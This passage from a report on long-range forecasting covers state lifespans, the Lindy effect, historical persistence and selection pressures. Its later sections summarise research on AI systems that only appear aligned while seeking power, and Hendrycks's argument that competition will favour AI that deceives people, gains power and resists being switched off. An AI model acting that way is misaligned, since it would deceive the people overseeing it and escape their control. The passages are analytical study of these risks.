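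Caves also wanted to know whether Gott would bet on the rule. In 1999 he collected the birth dates of 24 dogs from people in his department. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog would die before reaching twice its age, at odds of 2 to 1 in Gott's favour. Under Gott's rule, Gott would have had only an 11% chance of losing money overall.

The bet works because everyone knows roughly how long dogs live. Caves admits that nobody has comparable models for governments or journals, which he thinks is why Gott's predictions about them don't look absurd. To predict how long they will last, he would rather look at a government's popularity or a journal's accounts than at their ages. This is sensible for the next few years, but a journal's current subscriber numbers are little help in predicting whether it will still exist in the year 3000.

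### Why older things can still be safer

Caves's argument doesn't settle what the prior should be, and some reasonable priors do make age informative about further survival. The Lindy effect is the tendency of things with longer pasts to have longer futures. It is named after Lindy's, a delicatessen where people speculated about how long comedians' careers would last. The essayist Nassim Taleb attributes the effect to some things "age[ing] in reverse", growing more robust as they survive shocks. Ord shows that the effect can appear even if nothing grows more robust.

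Suppose a city has 1,000 new clubs. Half have a 5% chance of closing each year, the other half have a 0.5% chance, and these chances never change. In the first year, the average hazard rate is 2.75%. After 50 years, about 38 of the fragile clubs and 389 of the sturdy ones are left, and the average hazard rate among them is 0.9%. Someone choosing a club that will last should prefer a 50-year-old one to a new one, although no club has become sturdier.

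The same reasoning applies to a single thing whose hazard rate is unknown. Each year it survives is evidence against the higher rates, so its predicted remaining life gets longer even if the thing itself stays the same. Ord works through the case where the rate is constant but equally likely to be anything from zero up to some maximum. As the thing ages, its median remaining life approaches its current age, which is Gott's result. So Gott's rule can be reasonable for someone who holds that prior, even if the argument about random visits doesn't justify it.

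Ord's result holds even for something that is wearing out, as long as its hazard doesn't rise too quickly. A hazard that grows as a power of time still produces a Lindy effect if its scale is uncertain in the same way. A hazard that grows exponentially does not, which may be why the effect is absent in human lifespans. This is a reason to doubt that an old constitution is safe just because it is old. It might become more likely to fail every year even as the forecast for it improves, because its survival is evidence that it was sturdy to begin with.

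The Lindy effect continues indefinitely only if the forecaster allows for hazard rates arbitrarily close to zero. If the forecaster is certain that the rate is above some minimum, however small, the effect eventually fades, which matters for very long forecasts.

### An institution aged 250 years

Suppose an institution is 250 years old and a planner wants to know its chances of lasting another 1,000 or 10,000 years. The planner could use Gott's rule or assume a known hazard rate of 1 in 250 a year, under which the chance of lasting s more years is e^(−s/250).

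The planner could also treat the hazard rate as constant but unknown, and describe it with a gamma distribution, a common way to spread belief over a quantity that must be positive. A gamma prior has two settings, a shape and a rate parameter. The average hazard is the shape divided by the rate parameter, so a shape of 2 and a rate parameter of 50 years imply a hazard of 4% a year before anyone knows how long the institution has lasted. Each year of survival adds one year to the rate parameter. After 250 years it is 300, the average hazard is down to 0.67% a year, and

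P(lasts s more years) = (300/(300 + s))²

| | 1,000 more years | 10,000 more years | Expected remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gott's rule | 20% | 2.4% | infinite |
| Known hazard of 1/250 a year | 1.8% | about 4 in 10¹⁸ | 250 years |
| Gamma prior | 5.3% | 0.08% | 300 years |

The answers for 1,000 years differ by a factor of about 11. For 10,000 years, Gott's rule and the known hazard differ by a factor of more than 10¹⁵. The last column matters to anyone who values a project by multiplying its yearly benefit by its expected lifetime, because under Gott's rule that value is infinite. Ord warns that infinite averages like this depend entirely on lifespans far longer than any in the data.

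The gamma prior gives a better chance of 1,000 more years than the known hazard does, even though its average hazard is higher, because it allows for the institution being much sturdier than average. A *known* hazard of 0.67% a year would give only a 0.13% chance.

After 250 years of survival, the gamma prior leaves only about a 1% chance that the hazard is below 1 in 2,000 a year, but that 1% accounts for 96% of the chance of lasting another 10,000 years. If the planner decides that no human institution can have a hazard below 1 in 1,000 a year and removes those rates from the prior, the chance of lasting another 1,000 years falls only from 5.3% to 3.5%, while the chance of lasting another 10,000 falls from about 1 in 1,200 to about 1 in 3 million.

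The institution's history can't settle whether the planner was right to do this, because one institution's survival is weak evidence about its hazard rate. Here it favours a rate of 1 in 20,000 a year over 1 in 2,000 by a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1. A hundred similar institutions would provide stronger evidence, because over 250 years about 12 of them would end if the rate were 1 in 2,000, and about one if it were 1 in 20,000. But the planner would have to know that they shared a rate, and that it would stay the same for the next 10,000 years.

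A similar problem arises in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. In *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, Balbi and Grimaldi (2024) asked how long a signal from another civilisation would last if astronomers detected one. They allowed lifespans (L) from one year to a billion years, with probability density proportional to 1/L^α, so a higher α makes long-lived signals rarer. In their main model, changing α from 1 to 3 lowers the upper limit of the 95% range for the same detected signal from close to a billion years to less than 20 years.

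A planner might still have good reasons to believe in very low hazards, such as an argument that some future technology will protect institutions from whatever ended earlier ones. Those reasons would have to come from an understanding of what ends institutions, because the planner can't derive them from the number 250.

### Do states grow old?

States and empires may offer better evidence, because many have already ended. In *The Life-Spans of Empires*, Arbesman (2011) found that the lifespans of 41 empires from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE fit an exponential distribution, in which the chance of collapse is the same at every age. Their average lifespan was about 220 years.

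Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. They lasted 298 years on average, with a median of 210, and an exponential curve again fitted well. If the exponential curve is right, an empire has about a 71% chance of surviving another century whether it is 50 or 500 years old. Gott's rule would give the younger one 33% and the older one 83%.

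The good fit mostly reflects empires with ordinary lifespans. Ciliberti's database includes two empires that lasted about 2,000 years, the Pandyan dynasty in south India and Elam in what is now Iran. The exponential curve, with an average of 298 years, implies about 0.2 empires that old in a sample of 168. In one calculation, Ciliberti excludes lifespans over 1,500 years as outliers, and the average barely changes. Excluding them is harmless for describing a typical empire, but someone forecasting the next 2,000 years would be most interested in those two cases.

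*The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), by the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues, found that premodern states did grow more fragile with age. It used survival analysis, which actuaries and doctors use to study the risk of death. A state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, which allowed a few states to last for millennia. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* says the study covered 324 states and contrasts them with people, whose risk of dying doubles every six or seven years. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), the pattern also appeared in a second database of 291 polities.

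This is the opposite of the Lindy effect for the first two centuries, after which the risk no longer depends on age. States surely differ in how sturdy they are, so the fragile ones should tend to end first and the average risk among the survivors should fall, as it did with the clubs. If the risk rises anyway, individual states must be weakening fast enough to outweigh this effect. Even the constant risk that Arbesman and Ciliberti found would be a sign of ageing, unless all empires were about equally sturdy. Scheffer and colleagues don't establish the cause, but candidates include environmental damage, growing inequality and institutions that extract wealth for an elite.

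Part of the disagreement may come from what each researcher counted as an ending. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) describes the database behind the 324 states. An ending could be a full collapse, a change of political form such as Rome's from republic to empire, or a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. Kemp regards the dates as rough expert agreement and hopes to eventually separate real collapses from changes of elite. Ciliberti's database treats the Roman and Byzantine empires as one entity but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one. Kemp also left out city-states, as well as 30 polities whose dates or statehood were too uncertain, including Elam and Venice, two of the five longest-lived entries in Ciliberti's data.

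In China, whether long survival predicted further survival depended on the pattern in question. Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow?* reports that emperors' reigns between 221 BCE and 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years, however long they had already lasted. Chi Xu, one of Scheffer's co-authors, says that Chinese dynasties had an upper limit of around 300 years. The office of emperor lasted throughout the period Haywood studied, more than 2,100 years. Someone living under a 290-year-old dynasty would have had good reason to worry that it would end soon, but would have been wrong to expect the office of emperor to end with it.

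The same risk curve may not fit every kind of state. *Cliophysics*, a study of political regimes in Africa, found that in some countries the risk of a regime change was high at first, then low, then high again, while other countries had different patterns. Ciliberti looked for a warning sign in territory instead of age, and found that empires that lasted longer than average tended to shrink over the last fifth of their lives, while shorter-lived ones collapsed without shrinking first. This is of little use to a ruler, because nobody can identify the last fifth of an empire's life until the empire has ended.

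### Effects that outlast their causes

A planner may care more about whether an institution's effects last than whether the institution does. Economists have looked for long-lasting effects by linking present incomes and attitudes to events centuries ago.

Melissa Dell's *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010) is one of the best-known studies of historical persistence. Under the mita, which lasted from 1573 to 1812, the Spanish colonial government forced more than 200 Andean communities to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Dell compared districts on either side of a stretch of the mita's boundary where the land and the people had been similar beforehand. Household consumption today is about 25% lower on the mita side, and stunted growth among children is about 6 percentage points more common.

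In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (2011), Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon combined a 2005 survey of people in 17 African countries with estimates of how many slaves traders had taken from each ethnic group. People whose groups had lost more members to the trade trusted their relatives, neighbours and local governments less. To check that the slave trade was the cause, Nunn and Wantchekon also used each group's historical distance from the coast to predict how heavily traders had raided it. They then separated the effect of a person's ancestry, which works through inherited norms and beliefs, from the effect of where the person now lives. The effect of ancestry was at least twice as large.

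Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth claimed an even longer connection in *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012). During the Black Death of 1348–50, people in many German towns blamed Jews for the plague and murdered them. Attacks on Jews in the 1920s were about six times as likely in those towns as in others, and the Nazi party's vote share in 1928 was about 1.5 times as high. Of the 19 attacks recorded in the 1920s, 18 were in towns with medieval pogroms. But the sample included more than 300 towns, and most of those with a medieval pogrom had no recorded attack in the 1920s. The connection was also weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration.

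The economic historian Morgan Kelly thinks that many results of this kind could be statistical accidents. Nearby places tend to be alike in almost everything, including soil, religion, income and dialect. If two unrelated things both vary smoothly across a map, they will often correlate by chance. For example, a correlation of 0.3 across 400 independent towns would be very strong evidence of a connection, with a t-statistic of about 6.3, where anything above 2 usually counts as significant. But if the towns form ten regions, and all the towns within a region are alike, there are only ten independent observations, and the t-statistic is about 0.9.

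In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), Kelly tested 27 studies from leading journals by replacing the historical variable in each with spatial noise, meaning random numbers that vary smoothly across the map. In most of the studies, the noise commonly explained the modern outcome better than the historical variable did. He also replaced the modern outcomes with noise, and the historical variables could often "explain" that too.

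This is a serious problem for studies that compare places spread across a continent. Dell's design is easier to defend, since neighbouring districts on either side of a line should share most of their geography. A study that fails Kelly's test could also still be right, because his criticism concerns how confident anyone should be in a result. Nunn and Wantchekon, for example, found an effect of ancestry among people who had moved away, which similar soil or climate wouldn't easily explain. But such a defence has to succeed separately for each study, so the number of published results isn't a good measure of how often effects last for centuries.

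The results can also change as the data improve. *Multiple steady statehood* summarises research on whether places that formed states early are richer today. Studies using earlier versions of one dataset mostly found that they are, but a later study found that income per person was highest in places with states of intermediate age. Another study found that older states are less democratic today. Even if early statehood has lasting effects, someone founding a state thousands of years ago would have had trouble predicting whether those effects would be good.

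### What is missing from the record

All of this evidence comes from an unrepresentative sample of the past, because both travellers and historians are more likely to find things that last a long time. Suppose half of all states last 100 years and the other half last 500, for an average of 300. A traveller who arrives at a random moment and picks one of the existing states will find a long-lived one five times out of six. The states found this way will last 433 years on average, so generalising from them would overestimate how long a new state will last.

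Historical databases should reduce this bias because they include states that have ended, but a state that collapsed after five years may have left no records. Taagepera, who compiled the data that Arbesman used, observed that few empires or states have lasted a thousand years. The true proportion is probably smaller than in the databases, because most of the missing states were likely short-lived.

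Humanity's survival is harder to interpret than an empire's, because no humans would be left to study humanity if it had died out. People who ask how long humanity has lasted will always find that it has survived so far, whether it was safe or lucky. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence from past survival, but it is at least a reason not to treat 200,000 years of human history the way we would treat 200,000 years of observations of another planet.

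Studies of lasting effects are also prone to survivorship bias. Economists usually begin with a difference that exists today and look for its origins, and a study that traces one to the Middle Ages is more likely to attract attention than one that finds no link. Nobody has counted the medieval taxes, feuds and festivals that had no lasting effect. People in 1350 lived through thousands of local events that might have shaped their towns for centuries, and they could not have learned from even a perfect study of the pogroms which of the other events would matter in 1928.

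## Which selection pressures hold across many futures?

People in 1350 could at least have predicted that most towns in 1928 would have a reliable way of getting food, because towns without one tend to empty out. Some writers on the far future want to forecast the same way. They expect traits that help things survive and spread to become common, so they ask which traits do that rather than what people will choose.

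Selection requires three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Things must vary, their successors must resemble them, and the differences must affect how many successors they have. These conditions can hold without genes. For example, bakeries use different recipes, people who open new bakeries often copy recipes from old ones, and bakeries with better bread earn more money to open branches. Good recipes should therefore spread, even if no baker knows why they work. If a bakery's success depended only on luck, copying successful bakeries would not improve recipes over time.

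### How long a takeover needs

Suppose there are two variants, A and B, and each A leaves 1% more copies per generation than each B. The ratio of As to Bs then grows by 1% every generation, whether the total population is growing or shrinking. This ratio is A's odds, meaning its share divided by B's share, and

odds after n generations = starting odds × wⁿ

where w is A's growth relative to B's, here 1.01.

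If A starts with 0.1% of the population, its odds are 1 to 999. To reach 95%, it needs odds of 19 to 1, about 19,000 times higher. If the odds are multiplied by 1.01 each generation, this takes about 990 generations. A needs the first 230 of those just to reach 1%, so a variant that will eventually win can look negligible for a long time.

Now suppose the advantage switches between A and B every 200 generations, starting with A. In the first 200 generations, A's odds multiply by 7.3, which takes it to about 0.7% of the population. In the next 200 it falls back to 0.1%, and the cycle repeats, so A never gets past about 0.7% even though it has the advantage half the time.

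This gives a test of whether a selection pressure is robust enough to base a forecast on. In most of the futures that the forecaster takes seriously, the pressure must keep its direction for longer than a takeover needs:

duration of the pressure > length of a generation × ln(final odds / starting odds) / ln(w)

The time needed to go from 0.1% to 95% depends heavily on the size of the advantage and on how quickly the variants copy themselves:

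| Advantage per generation | Generations needed | If a generation takes 25 years | If a generation takes 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,860 | 246,000 years | 9,860 years |
| 1% | 990 | 24,800 years | 990 years |
| 10% | 103 | 2,600 years | 103 years |
| 100% | 14 | 355 years | 14 years |

The test is slightly too strict, since a pressure can reverse now and then and still favor the same variant overall. If A has the advantage for 300 generations out of every 500, it first reaches 95% after about 3,800 generations instead of 990. The arithmetic is also too optimistic because it ignores chance. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that a single new copy with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of establishing itself, so most useful new variants die out while they are still rare.

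Selection among states can be fast only if states copy each other, as they often do with weapons and taxes. The empires in Ciliberti's database had a median lifespan of 210 years, so only about 24 such lifespans fit into five thousand years. If selection worked only through empires dying and others replacing them, a trait would need an advantage of about 50% per lifespan to spread from 0.1% to 95% of empires in that time.

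### Farming, and futures nobody chose

The best historical example is probably the spread of farming, which Assadi describes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* Farmers could get more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so their societies supported more people. When growing populations fought over land, the farmers tended to win. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, until nearly everyone in the world was a farmer.

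Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, so most people would probably not have chosen farming if asked. But nobody could have asked them, because Stone Age people had no means of coordinating across the world. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody made the decision.

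Assadi's term "evolutionary future" covers outcomes like this one, whether good or bad. It doesn't cover a compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied, or the results of competition that people set up on purpose, such as an election or a regulated market.

The selection pressure favoring farming held across many places and cultures. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, including the Near East, China, Mexico and New Guinea, and it spread among people with very different religions and languages. Even if the farming population had grown only 0.1% a year faster than the foraging one, farmers could have gone from 0.1% to 95% of humanity in about 9,900 years, roughly as long as farming has existed. This calculation leaves out foragers who took up farming, who would have made the shift faster.

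Even so, the pressure depended on conditions. Foragers kept their way of life for much longer in the Arctic and in deserts, where crops grow badly. After the industrial revolution, more food stopped reliably increasing a society's population. Rich countries now have plenty of food but few children. Someone in 5000 BCE who understood the pressure could have predicted the spread of farming, but would have been wrong to predict that nearly everyone would still be a farmer today.

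### What competition might favour next

Several writers have used the same kind of reasoning to predict the far future. In the most mathematical attempt, *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked how colonists would behave at the edge of a civilisation that had been spreading through space for a very long time.

In the model, colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star with usable resources, build a colony, and then launch "seeds" towards other oases. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary, that colonies make their own decisions, that whoever reaches an empty oasis first keeps it, and that technology has stopped changing. G is the average number of a colony's seeds that survive the trip. If a colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in 500 survives, G is 2.

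Suppose colonies at the edge have a G of 2. Some of them could launch their seeds earlier or send them further, accept more losses, and still grow in number while pulling ahead of the rest. Their descendants would then become the new edge. This can continue until G falls to 1, at which point a colony that went any faster would die out. The surviving strategy at the edge is therefore the one with the highest

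distance between colonies / time between generations, with G at least 1

whatever the first colonists wanted. For example, if one group averages 10% of the speed of light and another is 1% faster, the second group is 100 light years ahead after 100,000 years. Neighbouring stars are typically only a few light years apart, so the slower group would find that others had already taken all the good ones.

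The conclusion follows quite well from the assumptions, but some of them are doubtful. Ten years later, Hanson wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that how our descendants act will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. If an authority could assign stars before anyone arrived, there would be less reason to race. The original model also leaves out differences in how hard it is to defend an oasis, and the edge is only a small part of the colonised volume. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up the broader worry in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, which looks for ways in which good values might be at an inherent disadvantage. One commenter on the talk put the chance that defenders would have the advantage in space at perhaps 80%, and guessed that colonists who care only about expanding would reduce the future's expected value by about 20%. These are guesses,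 but they show how much depends on the military assumption.

Nick Bostrom was more worried about competition at home. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he points out that people spend a lot of time on music, jokes, sport and love, which seem useless for survival. One explanation is that skill at these activities is hard to fake, so it shows possible mates and allies that a person has a healthy mind. Bostrom suggests that future minds might be able to prove their abilities with less effort, for example by letting an auditor inspect them. They could then give up these activities and spend the time working. In his most extreme scenario, they hand over one mental task after another to specialised programs until nobody conscious is left.

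Bostrom presents this as a possibility rather than a forecast, and his argument depends on several uncertain claims. Biologists still disagree about why people make music, and music might help people cooperate in ways that an inspection can't replace. Even so, the argument shows why it is risky to assume that selection will keep something just because selection produced it.

In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe used the idea of selection to explain why historians who study inventions closely find that people could have designed or used them differently, while those who look at whole centuries see societies moving in similar directions. He argued that both can be right at different scales, because military and economic competition limits which choices last. He calls this theory "military–economic adaptationism." In a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he explained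 that when one group adopts something advantageous, other groups eventually have to adopt it too or lose their resources to the fitter group.

Japan's rulers, for example, restricted foreign contact and lost interest in improving firearms for more than 200 years, which they could do because no foreign power was threatening them. Then American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had railways and a modern conscript army. Dafoe's theory predicts this modernization well, but it doesn't predict when the isolation would end, which a forecaster in 1700 would have needed to know.

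The pressure on states to modernise or lose also varies with the balance of power, so it is stronger in some periods than in others. Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System*, which covers about 200 years, found that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among several rivals than when a few states dominated, apparently because leaders feared attack or coercion.

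Hanson expects competition to also favour long planning horizons. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, he argues that constraints matter more the further ahead someone looks. A person who cares only about the next 24 hours can ignore work and food, but one who cares about the next decade cannot. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive the year but may not survive several decades. The odds rule gives the same result. If two firms each start with half the market and one grows 1% a year more slowly, the slower firm still has 49.8% after a year but less than 5% after 300 years.

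Hanson thinks evolution has given people shorter horizons partly because each child shares only half of a parent's genes and so gets only half as much of the parent's attention. If that halving repeated with each 30-year generation, people would discount the future by about 2.3% a year and care about descendants 300 years away only a thousandth as much as about themselves. Beings that reproduced by making exact copies wouldn't have this reason for impatience.

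Selection plausibly favours patience in the narrow sense of saving more and consuming less. It less clearly favours planning for the distant future, since a detailed 300-year plan based on a wrong forecast could do worse than no plan. Patience can also make savers a target for confiscation. English monasteries accumulated land for centuries, and Henry VIII took it from them within about five years.

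One reader of Hanson's essay concluded that if strong competition leads to much the same outcome whatever people do now, people who want to influence the future should concentrate on the possible worlds where competition is weak. The more robust a selection pressure is, the more useful it is for forecasting, and the harder it is for those subject to it to change.

### What twelve flasks of bacteria did

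Biologists have tested how often selection repeats itself. In 1988, Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor and put them in twelve flasks with the same small amount of glucose as food. Every day, the researchers moved 1% of each population into a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiplied a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. They froze samples every 500 generations, and can thaw them to compete old bacteria against new ones or to restart evolution from an earlier point.

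All twelve populations became much better at living in the flasks. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, found that after 50,000 generations the bacteria grew about 70% faster on average than their ancestor in direct competition. The populations gained most of this advantage early but were still improving at the end. A prediction in 1988 that all twelve would grow faster on glucose would have been correct.

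Some specific changes were just as predictable. Within 2,000 generations, all twelve populations had lost the ability to feed on ribose, a sugar that wasn't in the flasks. Cooper, Schneider and colleagues (2001) found that this loss gave a bacterium an advantage of only 1 to 2%, but that the mutation responsible was very common. The block in the Game of Life is likewise common partly because it forms so easily.

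The flasks also contained a lot of citrate, which normal *E. coli* can't eat when oxygen is present. Any bacterium that could eat it would have had a huge new supply of food almost to itself. All twelve flasks contained citrate from the first day, but *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reported that only one population had evolved the ability to eat it, after about 31,500 generations.

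The researchers wanted to know whether that population had evolved to eat citrate through a single very rare mutation, or whether earlier mutations had made this more likely. They thawed bacteria from different points in its past and let them evolve again. If a single rare mutation was enough, bacteria from any period should have been equally likely to produce citrate eaters. None appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples taken in the first 15,000 generations. Samples from generation 20,000 onwards did sometimes produce them. At least one earlier mutation had made the ability more likely to evolve, long before that mutation had any visible effect on citrate use.

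Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli*, disputed how unusual this was. They gave bacteria much longer to grow on citrate, with little else to eat, and obtained 46 separate citrate-eating mutants, some in as few as 12 generations. They concluded that Lenski's conditions caused the long delay. Both results can be right, because a weak early version of the ability had hardly any chance to benefit the bacteria between Lenski's daily transfers, whereas it helped them immediately in a harsher environment.

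A strong and constant selection pressure isn't enough to produce a variant. The variant also has to turn up, and every step toward it has to be useful. When someone argues that competition will produce a certain kind of state or mind, forecasters can ask whether there is an easy route to it from what exists now.

The experiment is also a very easy test of robustness. The twelve flasks had the same ancestor, food and temperature, so the experiment measures how often selection repeats itself under the same conditions. A robust selection pressure has to favour the same traits under different conditions, and humanity's possible futures differ far more than the flasks did.

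### When selection doesn't settle the matter

The most obvious problem for these forecasts is that conditions can change faster than selection works. Assadi mentions the saying that generals always fight the last war, which is a criticism only if the next war will be different. Suppose a way of organising armies has a 10% advantage, commanders copy it once a year, and it starts in 0.1% of armies. It will have reached only 1.7% of armies if new weapons make it useless after 30 years.

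This may be why many widespread practices today don't look very competitive. Assadi gives the example of many countries restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and could give them more energy with less pollution. Some constitutions and religious customs have also lasted for a long time without obviously giving anyone an advantage. Assadi accepts that choice and imitation seem to matter more than selection in the modern world, but thinks this could be temporary, because selection will have enough time to take effect if technology eventually stops improving.

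That reply is reasonable, but it makes the forecast depend on another forecast of when technological progress will end. A second reply is that some traits are useful *because* conditions keep changing. An army that quickly copies its rivals' inventions can keep its advantage through ten changes of weapon, even if no weapon lasts long enough to displace the others. Forecasters may therefore do better to predict general abilities, such as learning quickly or collecting taxes, than particular practices.

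Selection can also lead to more than one stable result. Driving on the left and driving on the right work equally well, as long as everyone follows the same rule. Once nearly everyone in a country follows one rule, the few people who follow the other will do very badly. Because a variant's advantage depends on how common it already is, the odds rule with a fixed w no longer applies. In the simplest case, whichever rule starts with more than half the drivers wins. We can therefore predict that a country will have a single rule, but which one depends on the country's history.

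The same could be true of much more important things. A society in which most people keep promises and punish cheats may be stable, and so may one in which most people expect to be cheated. Competition between societies could then favour the trusting one, since it will probably be richer and stronger. But this is slow if it requires one society to replace the other, for the same reason that selection among empires is slow. Competition may also favour whichever society is better at war, which need not be the better one to live in.

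A third limit is that the same selection pressure can favor people with different motives. Suppose a company promotes the salespeople who sell the most. Some of them will like helping customers, some will want the bonus, and some will want to run the company and fire their rivals. The company can't tell them apart by their sales, but they will behave very differently once they are in charge.

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, set out this problem for AI in *The Behavioral Selection Model for Predicting AI Motivations* (2025). They think of an AI system as containing various "cognitive patterns," which are internal tendencies that influence what it does. When a pattern leads to behaviour that training rewards, training strengthens that pattern. At least three kinds of motivation could do well under this process:

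- a desire for high scores in training, or for whatever else causes a pattern to be selected;
- a desire for something else entirely, such as long-term power, combined with the understanding that behaving well now is the way to get it;
- a messy collection of smaller drives that happen to add up to high-scoring behaviour.

Which of these patterns an AI ends up with depends on other factors, including which form most easily. Selection narrows down the AI's behaviour in the situations where selection took place, but leaves open how it will behave in new ones.

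This weakens some of the gloomier predictions about space. Colonists who eventually want to fill the universe with happy people could fly just as fast as colonists who want only to expand, if they put off building the happy worlds until the race was over. If they lose little by waiting, selection for speed wouldn't remove their values, because both groups would behave the same way during the race. But selection could still act if the first group stopped a little too early, or if its members cared less about their original aims after a million years of racing. A separate question is whether selection on values could ever stop.

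### When the conditions disappear

A selection pressure can hold for centuries and then vanish when the conditions that sustained it end. For example, a reader commenting on *Long Views Are Competitive* notes that for most of history, badly run states risked conquest by better-run ones. The reader argues that this has been much less true since 1945, when the most powerful states set up the United Nations Security Council and began to discourage wars of expansion. A state like Lebanon can now survive despite weak institutions and a poor economy. The Security Council is probably only part of the reason, since nuclear weapons and trade also made conquest less attractive, but any of these could change.

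*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about why institutions serve people. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and fight, and companies need workers and customers. A government that lets its people starve or drives them abroad loses much of its strength, so governments have a reason to look after their people even if their leaders don't care. In this report's terms, this is a selection pressure for institutions that keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative.

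Governments are under pressure to spend on their citizens because people are useful to them. If AI systems could do nearly all work more cheaply, including the work of soldiers and officials, a government could get its income and power without relying on its citizens. Governments that still spent heavily on their citizens might then be at a disadvantage to those that bought more machines instead. This could happen without anyone seizing power, through steps that each seem sensible at the time, such as replacing one department's staff.

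People might still be able to vote, own shares and go to court, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that these protections have also depended on people being needed. Strikes, for example, work because employers lose money when workers stay at home. They add that losing influence in one area makes it harder to defend the others, because companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to change the laws or shape what voters believe.

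Oil-rich states offer some evidence, since their governments can fund themselves without taxing many people. Several of them are harsh dictatorships, which fits the argument. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that institutions can outlast the pressure that helped produce them, at least for half a century. Norway still needs its people for nearly everything except its oil money, though, so it doesn't show what happens when a state hardly needs its people at all.

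The argument is strongest as a warning about extrapolation. Over the last two centuries, many countries became richer, better educated and more democratic at the same time. If treating people well helped them succeed because human labour was valuable, forecasts should not extend this pattern past the point where labour might lose its value.

### Does the argument apply to AI systems?

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems themselves and will tend to make them selfish. He expects AI systems to meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. There will be many different systems. Developers will base new ones on old ones, or the systems will imitate each other. Some will spread more than others, because companies and armies will adopt those that perform best. Selection could be very fast, since a new generation of software can take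 minutes instead of decades.

"Selfish" here describes behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. Hendrycks compares a company that tells its AI never to break the law with one that tells its AI not to get caught. The second system has more options, so it should do better on average, and other companies will feel pressure to copy it. He expects the same process to favour systems that deceive people, gain power or make themselves hard to switch off. If he is right, building one safe system doesn't solve the problem, because less careful developers could outcompete the one that built it.

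Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems could meet the three conditions but doubt the conclusion. They compare AI development to breeding domestic animals. Dogs vary, inherit traits and differ in how many puppies they have, but for thousands of years people have decided which dogs breed, and have often preferred the friendly ones. Customers might likewise prefer obedient AI systems, in which case competition between companies would favour obedience.

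Breeders can usually tell whether a dog is friendly, which weakens the comparison between dogs and AI systems. An AI system that only seems obedient could pass the same tests as one that is, so the tests would select for both. Hendrycks makes a similar point when he says that people may adopt systems that merely appear useful. The argument from selection therefore can't establish that the systems will be obedient or that they will be selfish.

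Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "went feral" and began to reproduce without human supervision, ordinary natural selection would apply and could be very dangerous. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much control people will keep over which systems get copied and how well people will be able to judge what they are copying, and Lewontin's conditions don't settle either question.

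## Will competition keep shaping values, or could values be fixed?

Selection on values could end if Lewontin's conditions for selection stopped holding. If the most powerful beings never died, or made successors exactly like themselves, there would be little new variation. If they also had no rivals, inefficient habits would put them at little disadvantage. Some writers think advanced AI could bring this about within a lifetime. Others expect competition to keep changing what powerful agents want as long as such agents exist. Spreading good values today might therefore influence the next million years, or only the next few rounds of competition.

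### How an institution might keep its goals

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature as locked in when there was notable uncertainty about it beforehand and far fewer outcomes are likely afterwards. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows of. Global value lock-in is when this happens to the values of all powerful actors.

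A locked-in feature can still change, since a society could be stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust. The line between lock-in and ordinary path dependence is also not sharp, because nobody has said how much uncertainty counts as "notable."

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human work at least as well as people, would make it technically feasible to lock in values. They go through what ended past institutions and try to show that an institution run by AGIs could avoid each cause.

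One is the loss of information. Stories change as people retell them, but computers can keep several copies of a file and repair any copy that differs from the majority. Suppose a file contains a trillion bits, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong every year. A single copy would pick up about a million errors in the first year. With nine copies, compared and repaired annually, a bit is lost only if at least five copies of it fail in the same year, which has a probability of about 126 × (10⁻⁶)⁵. The chance of even one lasting error in a billion years is about 1 in 8 million. As with the 200 states, this assumes that the copies fail independently, but a war or a saboteur could damage all nine.

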